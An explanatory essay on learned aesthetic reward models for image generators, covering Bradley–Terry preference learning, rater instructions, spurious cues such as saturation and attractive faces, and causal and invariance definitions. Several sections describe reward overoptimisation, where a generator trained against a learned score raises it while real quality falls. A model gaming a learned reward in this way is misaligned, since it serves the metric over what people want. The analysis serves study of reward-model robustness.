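# Popular taste and spurious cues in learned aesthetic rewards

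## How does a model learn what people like?

A learned aesthetic reward is a model that scores an image or a piece of writing by how much people would like it. Developers train the model on ratings or choices made by people called raters, then use it to steer image generators and language models towards output that scores higher.

Learned aesthetic scores tend to rise with features such as vivid colour, easy sentences, attractive faces and familiar phrasing. Some of this may reflect popular taste, meaning what most members of a stated population would choose under stated conditions. Some may be an accident of which pictures went into the data, how the rating task worked, or what happens when a generator trains against the score for a long time. Telling these apart requires knowing how the scores are produced.

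Generators need such a score because their first round of training does not give them one. A language model begins by imitating text that people wrote. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation rewards a model for reproducing poor examples as well as good ones. They asked people which of two summaries was better and trained on the answers. Image researchers later adopted the method almost unchanged.

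### From choices to scores

A model usually learns what people like from pairwise comparisons, which are judgements of which of two outputs is better. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected these through a free web application. A user types a prompt describing the picture they want, gets two images, and clicks the better one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the loser, and the user keeps comparing until they change the prompt. The paper's first experiments used 583,747 judgements from 4,375 people.

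Other projects ask people to rank several images, then break each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four images contains six comparisons, so Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, got 645,090 training comparisons from 107,515 groups of images. Their dataset is called HPD v2.

To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. It is the rule that the chance of A being chosen over B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

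P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose picture A scores 2 and picture B scores 1. For this difference of 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so raters should pick A about 73 times out of 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding ten points to every picture's score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

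The rule makes assumptions about taste. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time, so the model can't represent a cycle in which C beats A. It also puts everyone on one scale. As a result, a score difference of 1 fits two populations with very different tastes. In one, each person picks A over B 73% of the time. In the other, 73% of people always pick A and 27% always pick B.

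Some datasets make it possible to model individual users' tastes. Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes rewards fitted separately to the choices of each of the 631 users with the most comparisons. The usual practice is still to pool different users' choices. *FestDPO* (2026), for instance, lists the second version of Pick-a-Pic, with 851,293 pairs, among its data.

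Kirstain and colleagues began with CLIP, an existing network that measures how well an image matches a caption, and retrained it on users' choices to output a preference score, which they named PickScore. For each pair of images, training computes the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the user made and takes minus its logarithm as the error. If image A scores 2 and image B scores 1, the error is 0.31 when the user picked A, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. When the user picked B, the error is 1.31, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction nearly three times as strongly. For a tie, the target is a probability of one half. After enough pairs, the network can also score pictures that nobody has judged.

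The resulting models predict choices fairly well. On new comparisons, PickScore matched the user's choice 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human judges and 56.8% for random guessing, under a scoring rule that gives half a point for some ties. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but the human judges were the researchers' own friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the user had hoped to see. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on their test set, where two raters agreed with each other on 78.1% of pairs and the reward model agreed with raters on 83.3%. A network trained on many people's choices approximates the average choice, which predicts a stranger's pick better than another stranger's choice does.

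Developers have to decide how to handle this much disagreement. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each pair they annotated, and kept for training only pairs where the annotators' confidence level exceeded 95%. This makes the data cleaner but removes the pairs on which tastes divide, so the reward learns most from easy cases and still has to score hard ones.

### Filtering, ranking and training

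A developer who has a reward can put it to work before the generator exists, by filtering the pictures it will learn from. The best-known case does not use pairwise comparisons at all. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, wanted the attractive part of a collection of billions of web images. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes a predictor fitted to scores from 1 to 10 from three sources:

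- 176,000 ratings of AI-made images from a collection called Simulacra Aesthetic Captions
- 15,000 rated logos
- the AVA dataset, about 250,000 photographs from the site dpchallenge.com with the ratings people gave them

CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and the predictor multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Schuhmann also tried larger networks, some of which predicted the ratings with slightly less error. He kept this simple predictor because its ranking of the web images looked best "in our subjective view". He therefore used his own taste to choose between models meant to represent the raters' taste.

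The predictor gave a score of 5 or more to 600 million images with English captions, and the first Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, was trained on that subset. Only 625,000 of those images scored 6.5 or more. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the ratings behind the predictor mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Ma and colleagues used the same kind of filter to find high-quality photographs for their own preference data. They ran an aesthetic predictor over pictures from the internet and took the top tenth in each category, so an earlier reward helped choose the pictures people judged to train a later one.

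In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe an image generator built for stylistic range. They object that aesthetic scores can mark a blurred picture as bad when the photographer wanted the blur, so they use the scores only to discard images of extremely poor quality.

A reward can also rank finished samples. The generator makes many pictures for one prompt, the reward scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Kirstain and colleagues varied the random starting point, added stock phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt, and selected the picture with the highest PickScore. People preferred that picture to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time, and to the one an aesthetics predictor rated highest 85.1% of the time. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, did the same with their own reward and 64 candidates per prompt, discarding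 63 of them.

The third use changes the generator itself. In reinforcement learning the generator produces an output, the reward scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Left alone, this can go wrong in a predictable way. The reward is only an approximation fitted to a limited set of examples, and a generator under pressure to score well can move into territory where the approximation fails. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drift. The quantity that their summariser learned to maximise was

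R = r − β · log(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward for a summary, p_new is the probability the model in training gives that summary, and p_old is the probability the original model gave it. β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a summary that has become 20 times as likely loses about 0.3 points. The average of the logarithm over the new model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the term discourages the model from collapsing into a single way of answering and keeps its outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

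The probabilities in this formula are hard to compute for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over several dozen steps. Xu and colleagues instead passed the reward's signal directly back into the generator at a random step between the 30th and the 40th of 40. They replaced the penalty by continuing some of the original training alongside the reward training.

Such precautions delay the problem without removing its cause. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the term overoptimisation for the stage at which the learned score keeps rising but the thing people wanted no longer improves. Ban, Hsu and colleagues at Arena, a company whose public website lets visitors vote between images from two anonymous generators, fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to about 5 million of these votes (*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference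 and Rubric Rewards*, 2026). When they trained a strong generator on that reward alone, the reward kept rising while the quality of the pictures soon levelled off and then fell. They trained a second generator on the same reward plus a check on legible lettering, and it won only 26.6% of comparisons against the version they started from. An AI system judged these comparisons, so the figure does not directly measure what people like, though a second AI judge gave a similar figure of 28.5%.

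Developers keep using these rewards because they work when combined with other checks. Ban and colleagues added rewards for following the prompt and detectors for known faults, and their best version of the first generator gained 69 points on Arena's public ranking, which is based on people's votes. Lee and colleagues combine their aesthetic reward with three others, for prompt-following, lettering and anatomical errors, and still describe the aesthetic reward as the main driver of that stage of training.

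### The question put to raters

The people whose judgments trained these "human preference" rewards answered different questions. Schuhmann's predictor estimates how people would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?", which requires neither a prompt nor a second image for comparison. Pick-a-Pic users wrote the prompt themselves and were told to click the image they personally preferred, so a click could mean that they found the image beautiful or that it matched what they had in mind.

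The instructions for HPD v2 combine several criteria. Wu and colleagues asked for a ranking by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" and named two aspects to weigh, match with the prompt and image quality. An attractive, clean picture ranks above a distorted or blurry one even when the worse picture follows the prompt more closely, and the prompt decides only when two pictures are about equally appealing. In one example, the prompt is for a cat with two horns, and a cat with elf ears instead of horns ranks above one with a badly malformed body.

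Xu and colleagues moved furthest from asking people what they like. Their written guide for ImageReward defines three criteria: match with the prompt, fidelity (for example, Spider-Man should have two legs) and harmlessness. In most cases, fidelity and harmlessness outrank match with the prompt. The guide has no separate heading for beauty, although the researchers' own description of fidelity includes "aesthetically pleasing".

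Such instructions affect ratings, at least for portraits. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) found in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* that raters favoured attractive faces more strongly when asked about aesthetic preference than when asked about fidelity or quality.

The score also depends on how raters are selected. Wu and colleagues list their 57 contractors as "expert" in one table but state elsewhere that none had special training in art appreciation. Xu and colleagues rejected applicants whose answers agreed too little with those of the researchers and other annotators. Ma and colleagues required people to match a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs before starting. Each approach is a sensible way to get consistent data, but it also narrows whose preferences the score can reflect.

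### A choice without a reason

Whatever people are asked about a pair of images, very little of their answer reaches the network. A user might ask for a lighthouse at dusk and pick the first of two pictures. The first has a deeper orange sky, sharper detail and straight railings, while the second shows noon. The user may have chosen the first for any or all of these reasons, or because it looked like a poster they once owned. In every case, the training record contains only the prompt, the two images and which one the user picked. Xu and colleagues also had annotators score each image separately for fidelity and prompt match and tick boxes for faults such as malformed bodies, but the formula that trains ImageReward uses only the final ranking.

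Any feature that appears more often in winners than in losers can raise the reward. If orange skies win 60% of their comparisons, a network will predict the choices better by adding a little to the score for orange. The gain in accuracy is the same whether people chose the pictures for the orange or the better generator in the dataset happened to produce orange skies more often.

 Nothing in the pairs themselves separates the two cases.

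For example, the summariser that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human choices learned to write longer summaries. When they corrected for length, people's preference for its output over the human-written reference summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Those lost points may be an artefact, or they may reflect something people want, since a longer summary can hold more of the original. The correction doesn't settle this, because the right length, as Stiennon and colleagues say, depends on how a reader weighs brevity against coverage.

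Colour raises the same difficulty. While training their reward, Ban and colleagues randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images to make the score less sensitive to these surface properties. This helps if voters were drawn to saturated pictures by accident, but if they simply like strong colour, it removes part of what they voted for. Ban and colleagues also found that their generator produced cinematic photographs when the prompt asked for the style of a storybook illustrator. They treat this as a fault, and it plainly is one for that prompt, but it could still have come from a real and widespread liking for photographs.

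Saturation, length, photographic realism, a pretty face and a familiar phrase can all raise a reward in this way, but the choices alone do not show why, or which of these features reflect people's taste.

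## What does "spurious" mean in machine learning, and does it fit taste?

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other. It may be a coincidence, or a third thing may cause both. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, began with a sample of 65 papers on the subject and found very few that relied on the causal meaning. Researchers objected to correlations on four main grounds: a feature had nothing to do with the task, it failed on new data, a person would not use it, or it could do harm.

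These objections can conflict when a model learns taste. The sitter's looks affect which of two portraits people choose, so a reward that also depends on them matches how people choose. But someone who wants to know which portrait is better painted may still consider the sitter's looks irrelevant.

Two of these ideas can be defined more precisely. A feature is spurious under the causal definition if changing it alone leaves people's choices unchanged, and under the invariance definition if its association with those choices does not hold in a new population or setting.

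### Shortcuts and stress tests

The invariance definition draws heavily on work on image recognition. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) discuss networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. They call a rule a shortcut if it works on test data that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

They showed this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing on pictures that broke the pattern, because it had learned position rather than shape. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each separated the stars from the moons in training, so the network could classify them without using shape.

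The same weakness affects the accuracy figures for learned aesthetic rewards. PickScore's test used comparisons collected in the same way as its training data, so a shortcut would pass it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how much such a test can hide. They took AI-written answers that already had scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and simulated a judge who gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained rewards on the judge's choices, varying how strongly the two qualities went together:

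| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The usual test barely detects the problem. Both qualities affected the judge's choices here, so the rewards were wrong only in how much they weighted each. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

The causal definition has a formal counterpart in Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They started from stress tests, in which a researcher changes a detail that should not matter and watches whether the model's output moves. In their notation, X is the input, Z is the detail, and X(z) is the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

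f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A reward meets this condition for saturation if it gives a picture the same score however saturated the picture is. The condition concerns the model's scores, not people's choices, so a failed stress test does not by itself show that a cue is spurious. Under the causal definition, saturation is a spurious cue if changing it changes the score but not people's choices.

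Veitch and colleagues also connected the two definitions by considering settings in which every causal relationship stays the same and only the accidental associations change. Under some further conditions, the invariant model with the lowest error in the old setting also has the lowest error of any invariant model in the new one. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the intuition that how often things occur together varies more from place to place than how they work. The share of vivid pictures that come from good generators can change with every software release, while people's response to colour probably changes more slowly.

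### A preference for colour that nobody has

A small example shows how an accidental association produces a reward for colour. Suppose a dataset contains pictures from a strong generator and a weak one, and people prefer the strong generator's picture 70% of the time. Colour has no effect on anyone. The strong generator happens to have a vivid style, so it made 80% of the vivid pictures and only 20% of the muted ones. If a vivid picture drawn at random meets a muted one, the possible pairings are:

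| Vivid picture from | Muted picture from | Share of comparisons | Vivid picture wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong generator | weak generator | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 70% |
| weak generator | strong generator | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 30% |
| same generator | same generator | 32% | 50% |

The vivid picture therefore wins 0.64 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0.3 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 62% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward based only on colour would score vivid pictures about 0.49 points above muted ones. A generator trained on this reward would learn to raise saturation, but people would not like its pictures any better.

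Both definitions correctly classify colour as spurious here. If people choose between a picture and a muted copy of it, they split evenly. In a second dataset, where the 80% and 20% are swapped so that the weak generator has the vivid style, vivid pictures win only 38% of the time.

Real rewards use much more than colour, but a network that recognises good drawing will stop relying on saturation only if it recognises good drawing perfectly. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation of the same problem in text. A hidden cause makes some answers both better and longer, and the simulated raters care only about content. The reward measures length exactly but content only noisily, so length still helps it predict the raters' choices and gets a positive weight. A statistical correction brings that weight close to zero, which is correct because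 the simulation gives length no effect. Nobody knows the correct weight in advance for real votes on real pictures.

### Three ways in for a cue

In this example the cue enters through the dataset. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that something else, here the generator, influences both the feature and the choice. Arena's votes could easily be confounded in this way, since Ban and colleagues drew them from more than 100 generators over about 14 months. Any stylistic habit the better generators shared in that period would have won more often than its own appeal justified.

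The people who write the prompts can also cause confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more technical questions than other users and also like more technical answers. Something similar could happen on an image site where users judge pictures made from their own prompts. If people who love neon colours ask for neon cityscapes, a reward trained on their votes may also favour brighter colours when other users ask for cottages.

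Filtering can distort the data in the opposite direction. If an aesthetic predictor like the one Ma and colleagues used to pick photographs gives higher scores to vivid colour, a muted photograph passes the filter only when it is unusually good in other ways. Muted photographs would then do well in the comparisons, and the data could fail to show a real liking for vivid colour.

The causal definition settles all these cases in principle, because it depends on how people respond when only the colour changes, not on who made the picture or how it entered the collection. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random assignment of comparisons across a representative population the gold standard for measuring that response.

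The effects of the rating task are harder to deal with, though some are easy to call spurious. If raters tend to pick whichever picture is on the left, swapping the pictures exposes the habit, and position isn't a feature of either picture. But haste, small thumbnails and side-by-side display can make people respond to features of the pictures themselves. Suppose raters choose the more saturated of two copies 60% of the time when they glance at thumbnails, and 50% of the time when they study each picture at full size. An experiment can establish that saturation affects choices in the first condition and not in the second, but it can't establish which condition reveals what people like. Someone has to decide that, and the answer may depend on where the pictures will appear, since many pictures are mostly seen as thumbnails.

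Evidence on these effects is thin. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (*compar:IA*, 2026) describe a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. They say that showing the answers side by side makes differences more noticeable, but they present this as a benefit to users and do not measure it. The evidence for an effect of the task's wording is slightly better. Mannering and colleagues found that ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic preference, was less biased towards attractive faces than other rewards trained on people's choices. They consider the instructions a plausible explanation, though these rewards also differ in their pictures and raters.

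Developers already make some of these decisions without much discussion. For example, Ban and colleagues removed careless voters before training their reward. That is reasonable if carelessness only adds noise, but a quick vote for the brighter picture may also accurately reflect how people look at pictures online.

A cue can also come from the person judging. Someone may prefer a portrait because the sitter is attractive, or a landscape because it resembles the calendar in their grandmother's kitchen. They would choose differently if the face were plainer or the scene were different, whatever the dataset and however carefully they looked. The feature causes the choice, so the causal definition gives no reason to call it spurious, even if it seems irrelevant.

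Much of the recent work on causal reward models, which try to stop rewards for language models from responding to features such as length and flattery, also uses "spurious" for features that help cause raters' choices. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) created a simple case of confounding by adding "Yes, you are right" to the start of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, so that flattery accompanied the better answer without influencing the choice. Their causal diagram also includes an arrow directly from the spurious factor to the human label, which makes the factor part of the reason for the choice, because they regard raters' choices as often biased.

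Wang and colleagues' remedy sorts answers by the unwanted feature and penalises the reward when its scores are distributed differently across the groups. Applied to saturation, the penalty would reduce the reward's dependence on saturation whether the link between saturation and votes came from a generator that makes vivid images or from voters who love colour. Wang and colleagues say that the method recovers "true" causality, and explain in a footnote that "true" means what the user believes to be true.

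Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the unwanted features beforehand. They split a network's internal description of an answer into a part that sets the score and a part for everything irrelevant. A second network predicts people's choices from the irrelevant part, and training removes whatever information helps it do so. They report rewards that are less sensitive to length and flattery. But in the generator example, colour helps to predict choices, so this step would push colour towards the part that sets the score, even though nobody there cares about colour.

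Yang and colleagues also shift between two standards. In their abstract, they describe spurious features as having no causal relation to human labels, but in their method section, they describe them as having no influence on the "true reward". The difference hardly matters in mathematics, one of their two test areas, because a solution is right or wrong regardless of what raters think. A poem has no correct answer, so its true reward has to come either from people's choices or from someone's view of what they should have chosen. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) is more explicit about this. It estimates what the scores would be if two answers were equal on a list of biases that the researchers fixed in advance. A later section discusses whether anyone can justify putting a preference that people really have on such a list.

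### Tastes that do not travel

The invariance definition has a different problem with taste. Suppose that 75% of people in one country prefer a portrait with a gold background to the same portrait with a grey one, and that people elsewhere are indifferent. The gold background causes choices in that country, so it passes the causal test there. The link disappears in other countries, so the preference is spurious under the invariance definition. This seems wrong, because the preference is real even if people elsewhere don't share it.

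Eisenstein's example shows where the definition stops fitting. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a favourable review. Some group of reviewers may dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine one that uses "amazing" as an insult. A program that classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable should therefore ignore "pizza", but a program that learns what these reviewers like to eat should use it.

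Veitch and colleagues' result does not help here, because it assumes that causal relationships stay the same between settings. People in a new population may respond differently to the same picture. When a feature no longer predicts which pictures people like, the original correlation may have been an accident in the old data, or the two groups may really differ.

The definition is more useful if the population and viewing conditions stay fixed while the generators, prompts and websites change. A feature that wins only with one set of generators then looks accidental. But a link can be stable without being causal. Bell and Wang point out that tides and the brightness of the night reliably predict each other only because both follow the phase of the moon. Similarly, if every strong generator for several years has a vivid style, vivid pictures will keep winning across datasets, even if people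 prefer them for other reasons.

Even when a link reverses from one reward to another, the cause can remain unclear. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used several rewards to train generators that fill in missing parts of pictures. HPSv2, the reward trained on HPD v2, tended to favour bright, vivid and detailed results, while PickScore tended the other way. Both learned from people's choices between pictures, so the link with colour is not invariant. But their training data came from different raters, instructions and generators, so the reversal could come from the datasets, the tasks or the people.

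### Carnivals and funerals

Both definitions treat a feature as having its own effect, but the British philosopher Frank Sibley argued that what an aesthetic feature contributes depends on the whole work. Pale colours and soft curves may make one painting delicate and another insipid. Strong colour suits a picture of a carnival but may spoil one of a funeral.

This makes an average effect misleading. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the more vivid copy of a carnival scene and 30% prefer the more vivid copy of a funeral. In a test with equal numbers of both scenes, the vivid copy wins half the time, as it would if nobody cared about colour. A researcher who looked only at the average would call saturation spurious, although it affected choices for both scenes.

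Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, found a similar confusion in research on text. Some features that researchers call spurious are irrelevant: changing the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" leaves the verdict as it was. Others matter, but only in combination with their surroundings. The word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and which way it turns depends on the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues score each feature by two probabilities:

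- necessity, the chance that the label would change if the feature were different
- sufficiency, the chance that adding the feature would produce the label where both were absent

They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency. A director's name is low on both necessity and sufficiency, while the word "not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency. They concede that the definition may be too strict for language, since context can alter the effect of almost any feature and nearly everything would then count as spurious. If Sibley was right, context can also alter the effect of almost any colour or brushstroke, so nearly all of those would count as spurious too.

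The distinction affects what developers should do. When Joshi and colleagues removed a necessary feature from a network's representation, performance fell significantly. A reward that could no longer detect saturation would stop giving vivid pictures undeserved high scores, but it would also fail to detect garish colours in a picture of a funeral.

A reward can account for some context through the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, for example, that a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward on pairs of answers that differ in some relevant quality, then places the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The reward learns that a quality counts for some questions and not for others. For Sibley, the relevant context also includes everything else in the picture. Two pictures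 made from the prompt "a street in the rain" may need different colours, depending on the light and on who is walking there.

Changing one feature of an image alone is also harder than it sounds. Software can raise the saturation of a funeral scene without altering any outlines, but the mood changes with the colour, and the eye may go to a red coat in the third row instead of the coffin. Veitch and colleagues allow for such knock-on effects. In one of their examples, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer and more detailed review, which other shoppers find more helpful. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether such an association is spurious. If people reject the vivid funeral, one researcher may conclude that they dislike the saturation and another that they dislike the mood, and the votes are consistent with both conclusions.

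## Do people really prefer vivid colour?

People looking at photographs of natural scenes tend to prefer colours slightly stronger than the original's and to dislike much stronger ones. Vision researchers found this long before anyone trained an image generator on people's choices. They changed only the photographs' chroma, which measures how far a colour lies from a grey of the same lightness. Multiplying every pixel's chroma by 1.2 makes a green hill greener without making it lighter, darker or bluer. Image editors have a similar control, usually labelled saturation.

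Fedorovskaya, Blommaert and de Ridder (1993) concluded in *Perceptual Quality of Color Images of Natural Scenes* that people generally prefer images that are more colourful than the original. For *Naturalness and image quality*, de Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya (1995) had ten people rate altered photographs for quality and for naturalness. The two ratings mostly moved together, and any shift in hue lowered both. When chroma varied, however, people had a small but consistent preference for more colourful pictures that looked somewhat unnatural to them.

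In a later, more detailed experiment, Kuijsters, IJsselsteijn and colleagues (2009, *Influence of Chroma variations on Naturalness and Image Quality of Stereoscopic Images*) showed two photographs to nine employees of Philips Research and eleven students working there. Each photograph appeared at six chroma levels, from 0.4 to 1.8 times the original, and at five depths on a 3D screen, one of them flat. The participants rated all 60 versions from bad to excellent for quality, naturalness and depth, in separate sessions.

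Ratings of quality and naturalness both rose with chroma and then fell. Naturalness peaked at the original chroma and quality at 1.2, and both were clearly lower at 1.8. Participants viewed one image at a time on a 42-inch screen for as long as they wanted, so haste, thumbnails and side-by-side display can't explain the peak in quality.

The rise and fall is large, but the gap between the best-looking and most natural levels is small. The gap was statistically significant only in the 3D versions, where chroma accounted for about 0.1% of its variation, and not in the flat versions, which are closer to what image generators make. The experiments from the 1990s did find the gap in flat pictures, but they have the same authors and at least one had only ten participants. The ratings were also for "image quality", which is close to liking but not the same.

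Kuijsters and colleagues attribute the gap to how useful a picture is. Stronger colours differ more from one another, which makes objects easier to tell apart, and people count this towards quality even when they notice that the colours are unnatural. Earlier experiments that they review fit this account. People also preferred black-and-white photographs with more contrast than looked natural, while changing the overall tint, which separates some colours and pushes others together, lowered quality and naturalness equally. If the account is right, people who prefer the more vivid picture are responding to a practical benefit of the colour.

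### The right amount for which picture?

The preferred level of colour differs between pictures. When Kalenova, Toivanen and Bochko varied the colour of several scenes, observers rated some scenes highest close to the original level and others at a clearly different one. De Ridder (1995), in *Naturalness and Image Quality*, found that the preference for extra colour was most noticeable at the original lightness and shrank as he made the pictures darker.

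How much extra colour people like may depend on what the picture shows. Yendrikhovski, Blommaert and de Ridder (1998), in *Perceptually optimal color reproduction*, proposed that people judge the colours of familiar objects by both naturalness and colourfulness, which can conflict. According to *Color reproduction and the naturalness constraint* (1999), people are more consistent about what looks natural for skin, grass and sky than for a shirt, and the naturalness of the whole picture may depend on its most critical object. People should then accept less extra colour in a portrait than in a picture of a clothes shop, or of a dragon, for which they have no remembered colour.

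These findings are hard to apply to generated pictures, because a multiplier is relative to an original and a generated picture has none. Measuring the picture's chroma directly doesn't solve the problem. In *Multidimensional Structure of Colorfulness* (1995), Fedorovskaya, de Ridder and colleagues could predict how colourful versions of one scene looked from the average and spread of their chroma, but found no regular rule for comparing different scenes. In *Perception of saturation in natural objects*, Hedjar, Toscani and Gegenfurtner showed people two objects and asked which looked more saturated. People overwhelmingly chose the one with the lower average chroma, whose lighter parts were also its more colourful parts. A reward usually has to make this harder kind of comparison, between two different pictures made from the same prompt.

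### Two rewards that lean opposite ways

Shen and colleagues judged from sample images that HPSv2 leans towards bright, vivid, detailed pictures and PickScore leans the other way, but they did not measure saturation. Their scores do suggest why the same reward can help one generator and harm another.

They used two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. For each prompt the generator made 16 candidates, and Shen and colleagues trained it to prefer the candidate with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. BrushNet's ordinary output is vibrant and FLUX.1 Fill's is plain. After training on HPSv2, BrushNet's pictures looked excessively bright and unnaturally vivid to the researchers, while FLUX.1 Fill's looked good. OpenAI's GPT-4 model then scored the results out of 100 for visual appeal, structure and match with the prompt:

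| Generator | Ordinary output | Before training | Trained on HPSv2 | Trained on PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | vibrant | 79.4 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | plain | 83.9 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

The vibrant generator gained more from the reward that favours muted pictures than from the one that favours vivid pictures, and the reverse was true of the plain generator. The order was the same on a second set of test images. These results rely on GPT-4's judgements in place of people's, though GPT-4 agreed with volunteers on 86% of 500 pairs.

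The same pattern appears in each reward's scores for models trained on the other. Training FLUX.1 Fill, the plain generator, on HPSv2 also raised its PickScore, by slightly more than training on PickScore did. Training BrushNet, the vibrant one, on PickScore lowered its HPSv2 score. This would happen if both scores rose with colour at first and PickScore began to fall at a lower level of colour. The differences are small, though, and brightness and detail changed along with colour, so other explanations remain possible.

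One reward could favour vivid colour and another muted colour even if all their raters had identical tastes. Suppose everyone likes 1.2 times natural saturation best. In a dataset of pictures below that level, raters would choose the more vivid picture in each pair, so a simple reward trained on their choices would favour vivid colour. In a dataset of pictures above that level, they would choose the more muted picture, and the reward would favour muted colour. Shen and colleagues did not measure the colours in the two training sets, so we don't know whether this happened with HPSv2 and PickScore. Different raters, instructions or generators could also be responsible.

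HPSv2 and PickScore have opposite colour biases, but these barely affect their accuracy on ordinary comparisons. On the 500 pairs that volunteers judged, HPSv2 matched the volunteers' choice 82% of the time and PickScore 80%. A developer who compared only their accuracy would not learn that they shift a generator's colours in different directions.

### How a real preference overshoots

A reward can learn a real preference for colour and still take a generator far past the level that people like. Suppose liking peaks at 1.2 times natural saturation and falls with the square of the distance from the peak. If s is a picture's saturation,

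liking(s) = −5 × (s − 1.2)²

The 5 is an arbitrary choice that sets how strongly people care. All the pictures that raters see lie between 0.6 and 1.2. In that range people tend to choose the more saturated picture, so a reward with a single weight for saturation learns a slope of about 3, the average steepness of the curve between those levels. The Bradley–Terry model then gives these chances of beating a picture at 1.2:

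| Saturation | Chance the reward predicts | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 39% |
| 1.8 | 86% | 14% |

On new pairs between 0.6 and 1.2, the reward always gives the higher score to the picture that most people prefer. No other reward could predict people's choices more accurately in this range, so the usual test does not show what goes wrong at 1.8.

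The penalty for drift may not prevent the overshoot. When a generator maximises the reward minus β times the drift term, the best it can do is to multiply each picture's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescale the results so that they add up to one. Suppose its original saturation levels follow a bell curve with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.15. A reward with slope 3 then moves the whole curve upwards without changing its width. With β at 0.1, the value in the summarisation example earlier, the move is

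3 × 0.15² / 0.1 ≈ 0.68

The average picture now has a saturation of about 1.68. The reward predicts that it will beat the original average picture 88% of the time, but people would choose the original 72% of the time. A β of about 0.34 would have stopped the generator at the peak. Nothing in the reward identifies that value, because the score rises steadily through 1.2.

The error in this example comes from extending a line beyond the last picture anyone rated, not from the raters. Real rewards are large networks that can learn curves, but they need examples on both sides of the peak. Shen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on more pictures chosen by HPSv2. Scores from HPSv2 and three other learned rewards kept improving, while those from GPT-4 fell significantly in the later stages. The researchers suspect that the learned rewards share some biases. Colour may be one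 of them, but the decline could also come from excessive detail.

Overshoot complicates the causal definition of a spurious cue, under which a feature is spurious if changing it alone doesn't change people's choices. Here, raising saturation from 0.9 to 1.2 gains votes, but raising it further to 1.8 loses them. Saturation affects choices, so it isn't spurious by this definition, yet every point the reward adds for saturation above 1.2 is wrong. A developer therefore needs to know both whether people have a preference and over what range it holds.

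### Should a reward ignore saturation?

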